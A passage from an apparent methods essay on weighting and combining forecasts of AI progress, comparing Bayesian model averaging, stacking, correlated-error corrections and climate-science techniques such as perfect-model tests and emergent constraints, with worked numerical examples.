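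This sensitivity to priors is the most serious practical objection to BMA. Suppose a parameter almost certainly lies between −1 and 1, and the analyst gives it a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 would hardly affect the model's forecasts but would divide its weight by about 10 or 100. If an analyst chose a very wide prior for the slope of an extrapolated trend just to be neutral, the extrapolation would lose most of its weight to an expert panel for no good reason.

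Stacking was unstable with very few observations, and the held-out scores did not reliably predict accuracy on new data when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. A straight line with random scatter has three parameters, so by this rule it needs at least 15 observations. Costa found only seven AI systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

Yao and colleagues also applied stacking to real data, including a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh about whether they had switched to a safer well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model and very little to the most complicated one. But that sample is about 150 times the size of the 20-question record, and the households all faced the same decision.

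### The defense of BMA

BMA has the advantage of coherence. Its weights are probabilities, so a forecaster can update them one question at a time, in any order, and get the same answer as updating on all the questions at once. Stacking weights solve an optimization problem and are not the probability of anything, although they often approximate the share of cases that each source predicts best.

BMA also lets the forecaster use knowledge from outside the record, through the models' prior probabilities. In an example in *Rejoinder* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2018), these priors affect the BMA forecast but not the stacking forecast. A forecaster may have good reason to distrust an extrapolation before any question has resolved, for example because it uses a benchmark with faulty tasks, but ordinary stacking cannot take that into account.

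BMA does badly in the 20-question example because the list has only two sources, both extreme. Commenting on *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, McAlinn, Aastveit and West wrote that BMA's trouble is "not a failure of Bayesian thinking" (quoted in Gelman, 2018). A Bayesian who doubts both sources can add a model in which source 1 gives the better forecast with some unknown frequency, and put a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on that frequency.

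The marginal likelihood of this new model is 12! × 8!/21!, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ for source 1. If all three models have the same prior probability, BMA gives the new one 134 times the weight of source 1. On the next question, the combined forecast gives source 1's answer a probability of 0.59, almost the same as stacking's 0.60.

With good priors, this broader BMA is better than stacking when data are very scarce. If source 1 gave the better forecast on the only two questions so far, stacking gives it all the weight and assigns its next answer a probability of 0.90. If the forecaster also knows that similar sources gave the better forecast on about 6 of 10 earlier questions, and counts those as equivalent evidence, the Bayesian forecast is (6 + 2)/(10 + 2) = 0.67.

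Yao and colleagues agree that one larger model, with the candidates as special cases, would be ideal, but they recommend stacking when that model takes too much effort to build. For AI forecasts the effort is considerable, because the model has to describe how extrapolations, evaluations and panels can each go wrong. But even a rough version, such as one with an unknown error rate for each source, avoids the false certainty of choosing between two overconfident sources. Its weakness is that when the track record is short, the answer depends largely on the prior for those error rates.

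### What stacking needs from the record

Stacking needs resolved cases that resemble the one the forecaster wants to predict. Such cases are hard to find in AI forecasting because the data come in time order, the field keeps changing, and the threshold crossings of interest are rare.

The standard method ignores time order because it leaves out one observation and keeps all the others, including later ones. If an analyst leaves out a benchmark score from 2024 but keeps the scores from 2025, the model is tested on filling a gap, which is much easier than forecasting. Bürkner and colleagues measured the difference on 98 years of water levels in Lake Huron. When they left out one year at a time, their model had a total log score of −88.9. When it could use only earlier years, the score fell to −93.48. In their simulations, leaving out one point at a time overestimated forecasting performance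 most for series with a trend, which is the kind that AI forecasters extrapolate. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) likewise finds that this method does not measure how well a time-series model forecasts.

Leaving out one observation at a time lets extrapolations be fitted to data from after the point they predict, which raises some sources' scores more than others. A flexible curve that bends to follow nearby points gains more from later data than a rigid trend does, and an expert panel that stated its forecasts in advance gains nothing. The weights would therefore shift toward the most flexible extrapolations, which may be the least reliable when extended into the future.

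Because the field changes, even honest past forecasts may be a poor guide. Yao and colleagues (2021) explain that ordinary stacking finds the best weights for the mix of cases in the record. If the target cases are a different mix, the analyst can weight each past case by its type's share of the targets divided by its share of the record. For example, if threshold questions make up 5% of the record but half of the questions to come, each past threshold question gets ten times its original weight. This reweighting reduces the effective sample size. If all the targets are threshold questions but only 3 of the 60 past questions are, the other 57 no longer count.

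This correction also requires the record to include examples of every kind of target case. If no AI system has crossed a threshold, there are no past crossings to weight more heavily. The remaining record can then be misleading, because sources that forecast slow progress score best on every question until a system crosses the threshold.

In the running example, suppose the four sources had given the same probabilities (0.80, 0.76, 0.40 and 0.20) for five earlier threshold questions, and no system had crossed any of those thresholds. Stacking would give all the weight to the expert panel, as it would have after the first question. BMA with equal priors would give 81% of the weight to the panel and 19% to the evaluation-based estimate. The combined forecast would be 0.20 with stacking and 0.24 with BMA, compared with 0.46 for the average by kind of evidence. If a system then crossed the next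 threshold, the log scores would be −1.61 for stacking, −1.43 for BMA and −0.78 for the average.

Five "no" resolutions would be real evidence against the extrapolations if the questions were independent, but neither formula accounts for a possible shared cause, such as a temporary shortage of computing power.

### Partial remedies

Hierarchical stacking is a compromise between one set of weights for every question and a separate set for each kind. The 2021 paper by Yao and colleagues writes the weight of source k on questions of kind j as

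wⱼₖ = exp(αⱼₖ) / Σₘ exp(αⱼₘ),

where the sum runs over all the sources. The numbers αⱼₖ can take any value, and the formula turns them into positive weights that sum to one. For one reference source, α is always zero. For each of the others, αⱼₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, which the method estimates from the data. If σₖ is close to zero, source k gets nearly the same weight relative to the reference source on every kind of question. If it is very large, each kind gets its own weights. In between, kinds with few questions stay close to the shared mean, and kinds with many questions can depart from it.

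One test of hierarchical stacking used polls from the 2016 US presidential election and let the weights of eight forecasting models differ between states. The models predicted each week's polls from earlier ones. Hierarchical stacking scored best, followed in order by one set of weights for all states, weights fitted separately for each state, and the single best model. Its advantage was largest early in the year, when there were few polls.

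AI forecasters could treat benchmark scores, laboratory trials and threshold announcements as different kinds of questions. The threshold weights would then borrow from the longer record on benchmarks, but how much they borrow depends on σ. Suppose that source 1 has a shared weight of 0.625, while three threshold questions on their own suggest a weight of 0.20, with a standard error of 2 on the α scale. The combined estimate is approximately

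α = (a/s² + μ/σ²) / (1/s² + 1/σ²),

where a = ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 is the estimate from the three questions, s = 2 is its standard error, and μ = ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.51 is the shared value. With σ = 0.5, source 1's weight on threshold questions is 0.60. With σ = 2, it is 0.39. Three questions cannot show which σ is right, so the forecaster has to judge how similar benchmark and threshold questions are.

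The best weights may differ between kinds of question. Experts underestimated AI's performance on a virology test but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. For predictions in new areas, the 2021 paper suggests a useful check, which is to leave out one whole kind of question at a time. A forecaster could fit the weights to benchmark questions alone and see whether they beat equal weights on the laboratory trial. One trial would be a weak test, but it would involve the same kind of extrapolation as forecasting a threshold.

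A prior on the weights can keep them from following a short record too closely. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of positive numbers that sum to one. It has one parameter for each weight, and if all the parameters have the same value above 1, equal weights are the most likely under the prior. In the 20-question example, setting both parameters to 6 lowers source 1's weight from 0.625 to 0.57. The average score on questions left out when fitting the weights improves from −0.73 to −0.71, still slightly below the −0.69 for equal weights. The prior reduces the harm from fitting, but this record contains little evidence for unequal weights.

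Testing on held-out future data solves the problem of time order. Bürkner and colleagues do this with a backtest that moves forward through the series, and AI forecasters can test weights the same way. Pimpale and colleagues compared extrapolation methods in a backtest but did not fit weights.

Such tests use up data quickly. Bürkner and colleagues set aside the first 20 years of the Lake Huron series before making any prediction, which left 78 years to score. A forecaster who set aside 10 of 20 resolved questions would have only 10 left to score.

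If older questions have become less relevant, the forecaster can also give them less influence. In one formula from the 2021 paper by Yao and colleagues, a question from time t, measured from the start of the record, counts in proportion to 1 + γ − (1 − t/T)², where T is the present and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 0.1, the newest question counts 11 times as much as the oldest. In the election test, the researchers fitted the weights only to the previous four weeks, which was possible because new polls arrived every week. Questions about dangerous capabilities resolve far more slowly, so discarding the old ones could leave almost none.

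### What climate papers call BMA

The name BMA often means something else in climate science, which matters when borrowing weights or methods from that field. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. Individual performance weighting scores each model against observations and makes its weight proportional to its score, as the BMA formula above does. Ensemble performance weighting chooses weights so that the weighted average of all the models aims to match the observations. Climate papers often call this second approach BMA, although it is closer to stacking. One advantage of the second approach is that adding a copy of a model does not increase the total weight of the original and its copy.

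The ensemble approach draws many sets of model weights, in proportion to each set's prior probability and to how well its weighted average fits the data. Each set gives one projection, and the spread of these projections is reported as the uncertainty. But an average of models always lies within their range, so averaging narrows the spread even before any data are used.

If the weights of N models have a Dirichlet prior with parameter α for each model, the standard deviation of the weighted average is the standard deviation of the models' projections divided by √(Nα + 1). With α = 1/N, the divisor is √2, or about 1.4. With 38 models and α = 1, it is √39, or about 6.2. Both priors look neutral because they give every model the same expected weight, 1/N.

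Grusdt and colleagues found the same pattern in projections of global warming from 38 climate models. With α = 1/N, the 90% range of the unweighted models was 1.26 to 1.56 times as wide as the range from the prior weights alone. With α = 1, the prior weights gave a far narrower range, which hardly changed when the researchers added an independent estimate of climate sensitivity as evidence. A reader who saw only the final range might have thought the evidence had produced it. The researchers therefore recommend publishing the projections from the prior weights next to the final ones, and checking that the prior allows averages across most of the models' range.

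Their weighting also lowered the projected warming, but past temperatures could not confirm that this was an improvement. For 1950 to 2014, the typical error was 0.580°C with the weights and 0.582°C without them. Climate sensitivity affects long-term warming much more than it has affected warming so far, so the weights made almost no difference over the period researchers could check, even though they matter a great deal for 2100.

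AI forecasters would get the same narrowing if they averaged dates instead of probability distributions. The analyst expected a crossing in 18 months, with a standard deviation of 3 months, and the expert panel expected it in 48 months, with a standard deviation of 12. The equally weighted average of the two dates is 33 months, with a standard deviation of 6.2 if their errors are independent. Its 95% range, 21 to 45 months, excludes both original central estimates. Averaging the two distributions also gives a mean of 33 months, but with a standard deviation of 17.4.

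The wider distribution is safer for planning because the gap between the two dates gives reason to doubt the stated errors. It also allows for either source being roughly right. The chance of a crossing within 18 months is about 25% under the mixture but less than 1% under the narrow range.

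## Forecasts that share their errors

Two forecasts that agree may be two pieces of evidence or one piece counted twice. In the running example, extrapolations A and B agree closely because both analysts fitted curves to the same data. The combined forecast is 0.54 if A and B count as two sources and 0.46 if they count as one. BMA and stacking use only scores on resolved questions, so they can't settle which is right when few questions have resolved. Climate scientists have a formula that gives less weight to similar models, but models can be similar without sharing any error.

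### Ancestry, similarity and error

Dependence can mean that sources share ancestry (data, code, assumptions or people), that they produce similar output, or that they make the same errors. *From Many to One* (Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion, 2021) lists all three among the meanings used in climate science and notes that researchers disagree about which to adopt. Some shared ancestry is unavoidable. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) points out that research groups read the same literature, borrow each other's ways of representing the climate, and evaluate their models on the same data.

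The three do not always occur together. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) compared maps of temperature and air pressure from 33 climate models. Two MIROC models come from the same research center, but their maps differed greatly. When the researchers added a copy of another model, MPI-ESM1-2-HR, their formula also reduced the weight of MRI-ESM2-0, which has no obvious connection to MPI-ESM1-2-HR.

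The best weights depend directly on how correlated the forecasts' errors are, not on whether the forecasts share origins or agree. Shared origins are a reason to expect correlated errors. Agreement may be a sign of them, but forecasts can also agree because they are all accurate.

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, propose a definition that allows for this. Sources A and B are independent, given the truth S, if

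p(A | B and S) = p(A | S).

Two forecasts have independent errors if someone who already knew the truth would learn nothing about one from seeing the other. The thermometers meet this condition because anyone who knew the temperature could predict both readings. The two extrapolations don't, because if the right probability were 0.50, learning that A's forecast was 0.80 would be a strong reason to expect B's to be too high as well.

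This definition of independence depends on what the forecaster knows. Annan and Hargreaves sum this up as "ignorance implies independence", because someone who can't use B to predict A has to treat the two as separate evidence. A planner who doesn't know that A and B used the same data would count that data twice in good faith.

### How many sources an ensemble is worth

Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each has variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

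V = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The first term in the square brackets comes from the n individual variances and the second from the n(n − 1) covariances. With m independent sources, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent sources. Adding more sources raises the effective number toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

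| Error correlation | Two sources are worth | Ten sources are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | None |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit exists because each error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the individual part, and disagreement between the sources reflects only that part too. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, the spread of the forecasts is about √0.4, or 63%, of their typical error. Collecting more forecasts of the same kind doesn't correct this.

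The effective number describes the error of the sources' average, not the chance that the truth lies within their range. Annan and Hargreaves show this with an earlier estimate that one climate ensemble contained eight effectively independent models. Eight independent estimates would all miss on the same side only once in 128 times (2 × ½⁸), so the ensemble's range of climate sensitivity, 2.1°C to 4.4°C, would contain the true value with 99% probability. They consider this unrealistic given the limitations that all climate models share. Even moderate correlation makes a shared miss much more likely. If the errors of ten sources are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, all ten miss on the same side 18% of the time (2/11), compared with 0.2% (1/512) for ten independent sources.

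Correlation also changes the best weights, for which Cressie and colleagues give a general formula. In the running example, suppose that all four sources have the same error variance and that only A and B have correlated errors. The average of A and B has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, and inverse-variance weighting then gives the pair a combined weight of

1/(2 + ρ).

The combined weight of A and B is one half if they are independent, as in the plain average, and one third if they are exact copies, as in the average by kind. With a correlation of 0.8, their combined weight is 36% and the combined forecast is 0.47.

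An error that affects all four sources equally doesn't change the best weights. Because the weights sum to one, the error adds the same amount to the variance of the combined forecast however they are set. An error is a reason to reweight only if some sources share it and others don't.

Short track records give poor estimates of these correlations. If two sources' errors have an observed correlation of 0.6 on ten questions, the true correlation could be anything from about −0.05 to 0.89. Over that range, the forecast in the running example falls from 0.55 to 0.47, a gap about as large as the one between the two original averages. On yes-or-no questions, chance also affects every source's measured error in the same way. If two sources independently miss a true probability of 0.50 by 0.20, the differences between their forecasts and the outcomes will still have a correlation of 0.86. A forecaster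 therefore has to judge the correlation mostly from what the sources have in common.

The formulas also show that adding a less accurate source can help more than adding a more accurate one, if the less accurate source's errors are independent. If an extrapolation has an error variance of 1, adding a second one of equal quality whose errors have a 0.8 correlation with the first's reduces the variance by only 10%. Adding an independent source with twice the error variance reduces it by a third.

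### Adding a copy

A simple test of any weighting rule is to add an exact copy of one source. The copy contains no new information, so the combined forecast should not change.

Equal weights fail this test. Extrapolation A, the evaluation-based estimate and the expert panel's forecast have an average of 0.47, and adding a copy of A raises it to 0.55.

BMA also fails if the forecaster gives every entry on the list the same prior probability. In the earlier case of five thresholds that no system had crossed, BMA gave the evaluation-based estimate a weight of 19%. Adding a copy of that estimate raises the combined weight of the two to 32% and the forecast from 0.24 to 0.27. The forecaster can prevent this by splitting the original's prior probability between the two entries, but only if they know that one is a copy of the other.

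Adding a copy of a source doesn't change the best mixture in stacking, because the copy makes no new mixtures possible. The ensemble fitting that Grusdt and colleagues describe has the same advantage. But stacking can lose it if the forecaster protects against a short record by adding a prior that favors equal weights, because that prior also favors duplicated sources. In the 20-question example, such a prior gave source 1 a weight of 0.57. With a copy of source 2 added and the same prior parameter of 6 for each entry, source 1's weight falls to 0.47, and the mixture leans toward source 2's answers.

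### The climate formula

The 2017 paper by Knutti and colleagues deals with copies directly. It gives model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)),

where the sum runs over all the other models. The researchers then rescale the weights to sum to one.

The numerator is larger for more accurate models. Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, measured as the typical difference across a chosen set of maps and trends. The numerator is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly, 0.37 for one at a distance of σ_D, and 0.02 for one twice as far away.

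The denominator counts near-copies of model i, where Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. Another model adds 1 to the denominator if it is identical to model i and almost nothing if it is very different. Two identical models with no other close neighbors each have a denominator of 2, so each gets half the weight that one would have had alone.

The two widths set how strongly these distances count. A very large σ_D makes the numerators almost equal, while a very small σ_D gives nearly all the weight to a few models. The similarity width, σ_S, has no effect on the models' relative weights at either extreme. If it is tiny, only exact copies count as similar, and if it is huge, every model counts as a copy of every other, so all the weights shrink equally.

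In the running example, no record shows which source is more accurate, so the numerators are equal and cancel. If A and B count as copies of each other and the other two sources as unrelated, the weights before rescaling are ½, ½, 1 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 3, gives final weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, and a forecast of 0.46. The climate formula gives the same answer as the average by kind of evidence.

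This works because the forecaster decided that A and B were copies by looking at their data. Measuring similarity from the forecasts would be much less reliable. If the distance is the difference between two probabilities, a σ_S of 0.1 gives a combined forecast of 0.47. A σ_S of 0.3 gives 0.51, because the evaluation-based estimate and the panel are only 0.20 apart and now count as near-copies too, although nothing suggests that they share an error. Shared code can leave a recognizable pattern in the thousands of values in a climate model's maps, but not in a single probability.

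The formula passes the duplication test exactly only if every other model is either identical to the copied one or very different from it. Suppose two models have a similarity term of 0.5, so each has a weight of 1/1.5 = 0.67 before rescaling. If one of them is copied, the original and its copy together have a weight of 2/2.5 = 0.80, and the other model has 1/2 = 0.50. The copied model's share of the total weight, including its copy, rises from 50% to 62%.

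Brunner and colleagues tested duplication on real models by entering one run of a model as if it were a separate model. The weight of MIROC6, which has no close neighbors, fell by almost half, and no other model lost weight. The weight of MPI-ESM1-2-HR fell by only about 20%, and several models that share components with it also lost weight. The formula gives a fall of roughly 20% when the denominator rises from 4 to 5, as would happen if the model already had three near-copies in the ensemble.

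### Treating each model as the truth

Someone still has to choose the widths, and the best way would be to check the weights against real outcomes. Knutti and colleagues explain that climate scientists can rarely do this because older records are short and noisy, a few decades are often too short for the trend to stand out from natural variability, and modelers have already used the recent data to build their models.

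They use a perfect-model test instead, which treats each model in turn as the truth. Brunner and colleagues removed one model from the ensemble and treated its simulated climate for 1980–2014 as if it were the observed record. They scored the remaining models against that record, calculated their weights, and compared the weighted projection with the future climate the removed model had simulated. They repeated this for every model.

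They set σ_D to 0.43, the smallest value for which 80% of the removed models' futures fell within the weighted projection's 10–90% range. A smaller value would have produced overconfident projections. They set σ_S to 0.54 using repeated runs of the same model, which show how far apart true copies can be.

The test also helped Brunner and colleagues choose how to measure a model's accuracy. A model's past warming trend was the best single predictor of its future warming, but the trend varied as much between runs of one model as between different models. They therefore gave the trend half the weight in their accuracy measure and divided the rest among four measures of temperature and pressure patterns and variability.

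For a harder test, they treated each of 27 models from the previous generation as the truth and left out its direct relatives. Weighting improved a score for the whole projected distribution by about 17% on average. It made the projection worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. In the worst case, the weights lowered the projected warming, but the model treated as the truth later warmed more than the unweighted average.

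With real observations, the best model got about four times an equal share of the weight, and the three lowest-ranked models each got less than a twentieth of an equal share. Under high emissions, the weighting lowered projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. The likely range narrowed by 13%, to 3.1°C to 4.6°C, almost entirely because its upper end fell. Some of that reduction may not last, because the weights depend partly on recent warming, which Gyuleva and colleagues have since corrected for natural fluctuations.

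Dependence between models can also distort perfect-model tests. If a close relative of the removed model stays in the ensemble, it easily gets a high weight, and the method looks better than it is. In their study of Arctic sea ice, Knutti and colleagues got a σ_D of 0.37 using all the runs but 0.57 using only one model per institution, which would make the uncertainty ranges about 20% wider. An error that every model shares is worse, because the test can't detect it. Knutti and colleagues think a weighting method has to pass the test, but they don't regard passing as proof that the method works.

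### Models that agree because they are right

The main objection to the climate formula is that it can give models less weight for being accurate. Annan and Hargreaves point out that two models can't be further from each other than the sum of their distances from reality, so good models are bound to be fairly similar. If two models with unrelated errors are each at a distance of 0.2 from the observations, they would typically be about 0.28 apart, and with Brunner and colleagues' σ_S, the formula would divide each model's weight by 1.76. Two such models at a distance of 1 would typically be 1.41 apart and would lose almost no weight.

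Knutti and colleagues accept that their formula might penalize converging models "unjustly", but argue that it can distinguish convergence from duplication because real models are much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other. Their results also hardly depended on the strength of the similarity penalty.

Brunner and colleagues reduce the problem further by measuring accuracy and similarity with different quantities. They judge similarity partly by absolute temperature, where models' biases are unrelated to how much warming they project. Two models with the same odd bias probably share code, but they may show the same correct trend just because both are right. AI forecasters could likewise look for shared mistakes, such as two extrapolations that both assume a 100% ceiling on a benchmark with faulty tasks.

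Other climate scientists instead give more weight to models near the ensemble average, because they treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Katzenberger and colleagues warn that weighting can favor structurally similar models with mainstream results over outliers that contain useful information. In their 2026 review, they report that the field still has no generally accepted definition of independence. Whether to reward or penalize agreement should therefore depend on why the models agree, which may not be clear from their output alone.

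### What AI forecasts have in common

Many AI forecasts rely on the same few inputs. Tracing what a forecast relies on is easier than measuring how closely its errors correlate with those of other forecasts.

| Shared input | How forecasts use it | Error it could spread |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Analysts extrapolate them, and Ho and colleagues convert their ability scale into them | The tasks are tidier than real work |
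| Epoch AI's data on training compute | Analysts extrapolate the trend, and Epoch AI has also built forecasting models of AI timelines and automation | Estimates for secretive developers are wrong |
| Published scaling laws | Forecasting models based on computing power use them to link compute to performance | The relationship changes, or better scores don't mean more dangerous abilities |
| Releases of new AI systems | Prediction platforms react within days, and experts have seen the results before the next survey | Everyone overreacts or underreacts to the same news |

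Experts also know things that are not in these inputs, so their errors are not perfectly correlated with those of the extrapolations. But an expert who looks at a chart of time horizons and expects the line to continue is extrapolating, even if the forecast is recorded as a survey response. A panel of such experts shares some error with A and B. The average by kind of evidence treats the panel as independent, so it still gives too much weight to the trend data.

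A source is less likely to share the errors of other sources when its data were collected separately. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could have given a misleading result because it was small or its volunteers differed from real attackers, but a mistaken benchmark trend would not have affected that result.

### Did three methods move independently?

In a RAND study, Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction platforms and forecasting models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people). They conclude that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal".

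The median date in a survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. The median on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In 2020, Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model that compares computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses, gave a median of around 2050. Analysts who put newer trend data into such models get dates around 2030.

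These methods are not independent by Annan and Hargreaves' definition. Even someone who knew the true date would, on learning that the survey's forecast had moved 13 years earlier, become more confident that Metaculus's forecast had moved earlier too, because both groups of forecasters saw the same releases and benchmark results.

The study contains much of the evidence that the forecasts are not independent. It says that the field has few independent forecasting models and few people who build them, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". It cites an "independent European policy assessment" in support, but describes it as "reviewing the same evidence", and RAND published that assessment too. The study is more careful about investment by AI companies, warning that the companies' forecasts and spending reinforce each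 other, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

Suppose the forecasts from all three methods move earlier, and each is twice as likely to do so if advanced AI is near as if it is not. If the shifts are independent, they multiply the odds by eight and raise a probability of 50% to 89%. If all three shifts only reflect the same news, the odds double and the probability rises to 67%. If the methods' errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the three methods provide as much information as 1.36 independent ones, which multiplies the odds by 2.6 and raises the probability to 72%.

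So the shift is evidence, but much weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be. The news that all three methods responded to may well have been accurate. AI did improve faster than most forecasters had expected, and any sensible method should have responded. The methods also agree less about dates than about direction. Their medians range from about 2030 to 2047, partly because Metaculus uses an easier definition than the survey.

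### A perfect-model test for AI forecasts

AI forecasters could run a perfect-model test on any forecasting models that simulate both a measurable past and a future. They would treat one model's simulated benchmark history as the real record, remove that model and any closely related ones, and weight the rest by how well they fit that history. They would then compare the weighted forecast with the future the removed model simulated, and repeat the test with many simulated histories to allow for noise. The test comes from climate science, and its application to AI forecasting is an inference.

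Four hypothetical forecasting models illustrate what the test could reveal. Each describes growth in AI ability in units per year on the scale by Ho and colleagues. The past rates, 0.55 and 0.69, come from Ho and colleagues' two estimates, but the changes in the last two rows are invented. The weighting rule gives equal weight to the models whose past rates are closest to the true past rate and no weight to the rest.

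| Model treated as the truth | Past growth | Future growth | Equal-weight forecast | Forecast weighted by past fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, slower | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Steady, faster | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| AI speeds up research | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Computing power runs short | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Weighting by past fit makes the forecast worse in three of the four cases and doesn't improve it in the other. Three of the models have the same past and differ only in what happens next, so past fit can't distinguish between them. Four models are far too few for a real test, but a forecaster who got the same result from a larger test would know to keep equal weights.

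Such a test is hard to run on expert panels, because experts can't forget the real history and forecast from an invented one. Researchers could show them unlabeled simulated charts, but that would test how they read charts and leave out the wider knowledge that makes a panel worth consulting.

The test also covers only futures that someone has modeled. AI forecasts lack the physical basis that climate models have, so there is less reason to expect the real future to resemble a modeled one. Passing the test would therefore be weaker evidence for a set of weights here than in climate science. To tell the last three rows of the table apart, forecasters would need to measure something now that differs between them, such as how much AI systems already speed up research.

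## Emergent constraints and the conditions they need

To narrow a projection, climate scientists look for something observable that varies with the projected quantity from model to model in an ensemble, then measure it in the real world. They call this an emergent constraint. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project did something similar when it kept only the runs of its forecasting model that matched a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Climate scientists have argued for years about when such a step is safe.

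### Snow in spring and snow in 2100

*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, by Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, explains the method with a 2006 study of snow by Hall and Qu. Snow reflects sunlight, so when it melts, the darker ground absorbs more heat and causes further warming. Climate models disagree about how strong this feedback will be over the coming century, and nobody can measure that yet. But snow also melts every spring, and satellites can measure how much reflectivity falls for each degree of spring warming. Models that show a steep fall in spring tend to show a steep fall for each degree of long-term warming too.

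Let xᵢ be the spring change in model i and yᵢ its long-term feedback. The researcher fits a straight line across the models,

yᵢ = a + bxᵢ + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the distance of model i from the line. Inserting the real measurement, x₀, gives the constrained projection, a + bx₀.

How much the range narrows depends on r, the correlation between x and y across the models, and k, the standard deviation of the measurement error divided by the standard deviation of x across the models. The fitted line leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance in y unexplained, and measurement error adds back a share r²k². If the fitted line is accurate, the new range is √(1 − r² + r²k²) times as wide as the old one.

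| Correlation across models | Width with a perfect measurement | Width if the measurement error is half the models' spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 63% |

If the measurement error is as large as the models' spread (k = 1), the range does not narrow, no matter how strong the correlation is.

The calculation implicitly assumes that the relationship is as likely to hold for the real world as for another member of the ensemble. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021) call this assumption exchangeability in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*. If the real world can depart from the line in a way that no model does, the projection needs extra variance to account for the discrepancy. Suppose the original standard deviation is 1 and the correlation is 0.9, so that a perfect measurement reduces the standard deviation to 0.44.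 Adding a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to 0.66. The regression cannot be used to estimate the size of this discrepancy, because every point on the plot is a model.

The premise is fairly easy to accept for snow, because melting exposes dark ground in April for the same reason it will in 2100.

### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is a harder target because it depends on many processes at once, above all on clouds. Cox and colleagues proposed in 2018 to estimate it from natural variations in global temperature. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a very simple climate model, which treats the whole ocean as one layer:

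C dT/dt = F − λT.

T is the warming, F is the extra heating, C is the heat capacity, and λ is how much more heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. Under constant heating, the warming settles at F/λ, so a small λ means a high sensitivity.

Now replace the constant heating with random disturbances of strength Q. The temperature then varies with a standard deviation of Q/√(2λC), and the correlation between one year's temperature and the next is α = e^(−λ/C). Dividing the standard deviation by √(−ln α), which equals √(λ/C), gives

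ψ = Q/(λ√2).

The heat capacity cancels, leaving a quantity proportional to 1/λ, as the final warming is. If the disturbances are equally strong in every model, a plot of sensitivity against ψ is a straight line, and a researcher who calculates ψ from the temperature record can read the sensitivity off the line.

Sanderson and colleagues questioned whether anyone can measure purely natural variability in the real world while greenhouse gases are warming the planet. Caldwell and colleagues argued in 2018 that a constraint needs both a correlation and a plausible mechanism linking the observable to the future response.

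Their demand makes sense because climate models produce a huge number of outputs and there are few models. If a researcher searches 1,000 outputs unrelated to sensitivity across 20 independent models, about one output will correlate with sensitivity at 0.68 or more, in either direction, by chance. That correlation would appear to narrow the range by 27%. If shared code makes the 20 models equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance correlation rises to 0.87, which would appear to halve the range.

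New models offer a further check because nobody used them to find the relationship. Sanderson and colleagues cite studies, including one by Schlund and colleagues in 2020, showing that some constraints were overconfident because newer models fell far from the earlier line. If such outliers reduce a correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, the constrained range becomes 44% wider.

Several papers also used emergent constraints to state confident but inconsistent bounds for the same climate quantities. Scientists still debate whether to include emergent constraints at all when they assess climate sensitivity from all the evidence.

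### A strong correlation can come from a missing ocean

A constraint can mislead even when it has a good mechanism and its correlation is not a chance result of a search. Sanderson and colleagues argue that strong correlations are most likely to appear when all the models share the same simplification, because the models then have fewer ways to differ.

Climate scientists first saw this in ensembles made by varying the settings of a single climate model. Constraints are easy to find there because the observable and the future response both depend on the same few settings. One early study of a very large ensemble of this type found statistically solid relationships between observables and climate sensitivity, but they failed to predict the sensitivity of models with other structures.

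An ensemble of models can have the same problem if the models share assumptions. Many climate models, for example, use similar formulas for how soil releases carbon as it warms. A simple function of soil temperature and plant growth explains most of the soil carbon in one generation of models, but it does not reproduce the carbon in real soils. A constraint drawn from those models may do little more than tune a formula they all share.

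To show the effect, Sanderson and colleagues compared the one-layer model with a version that adds a deep ocean:

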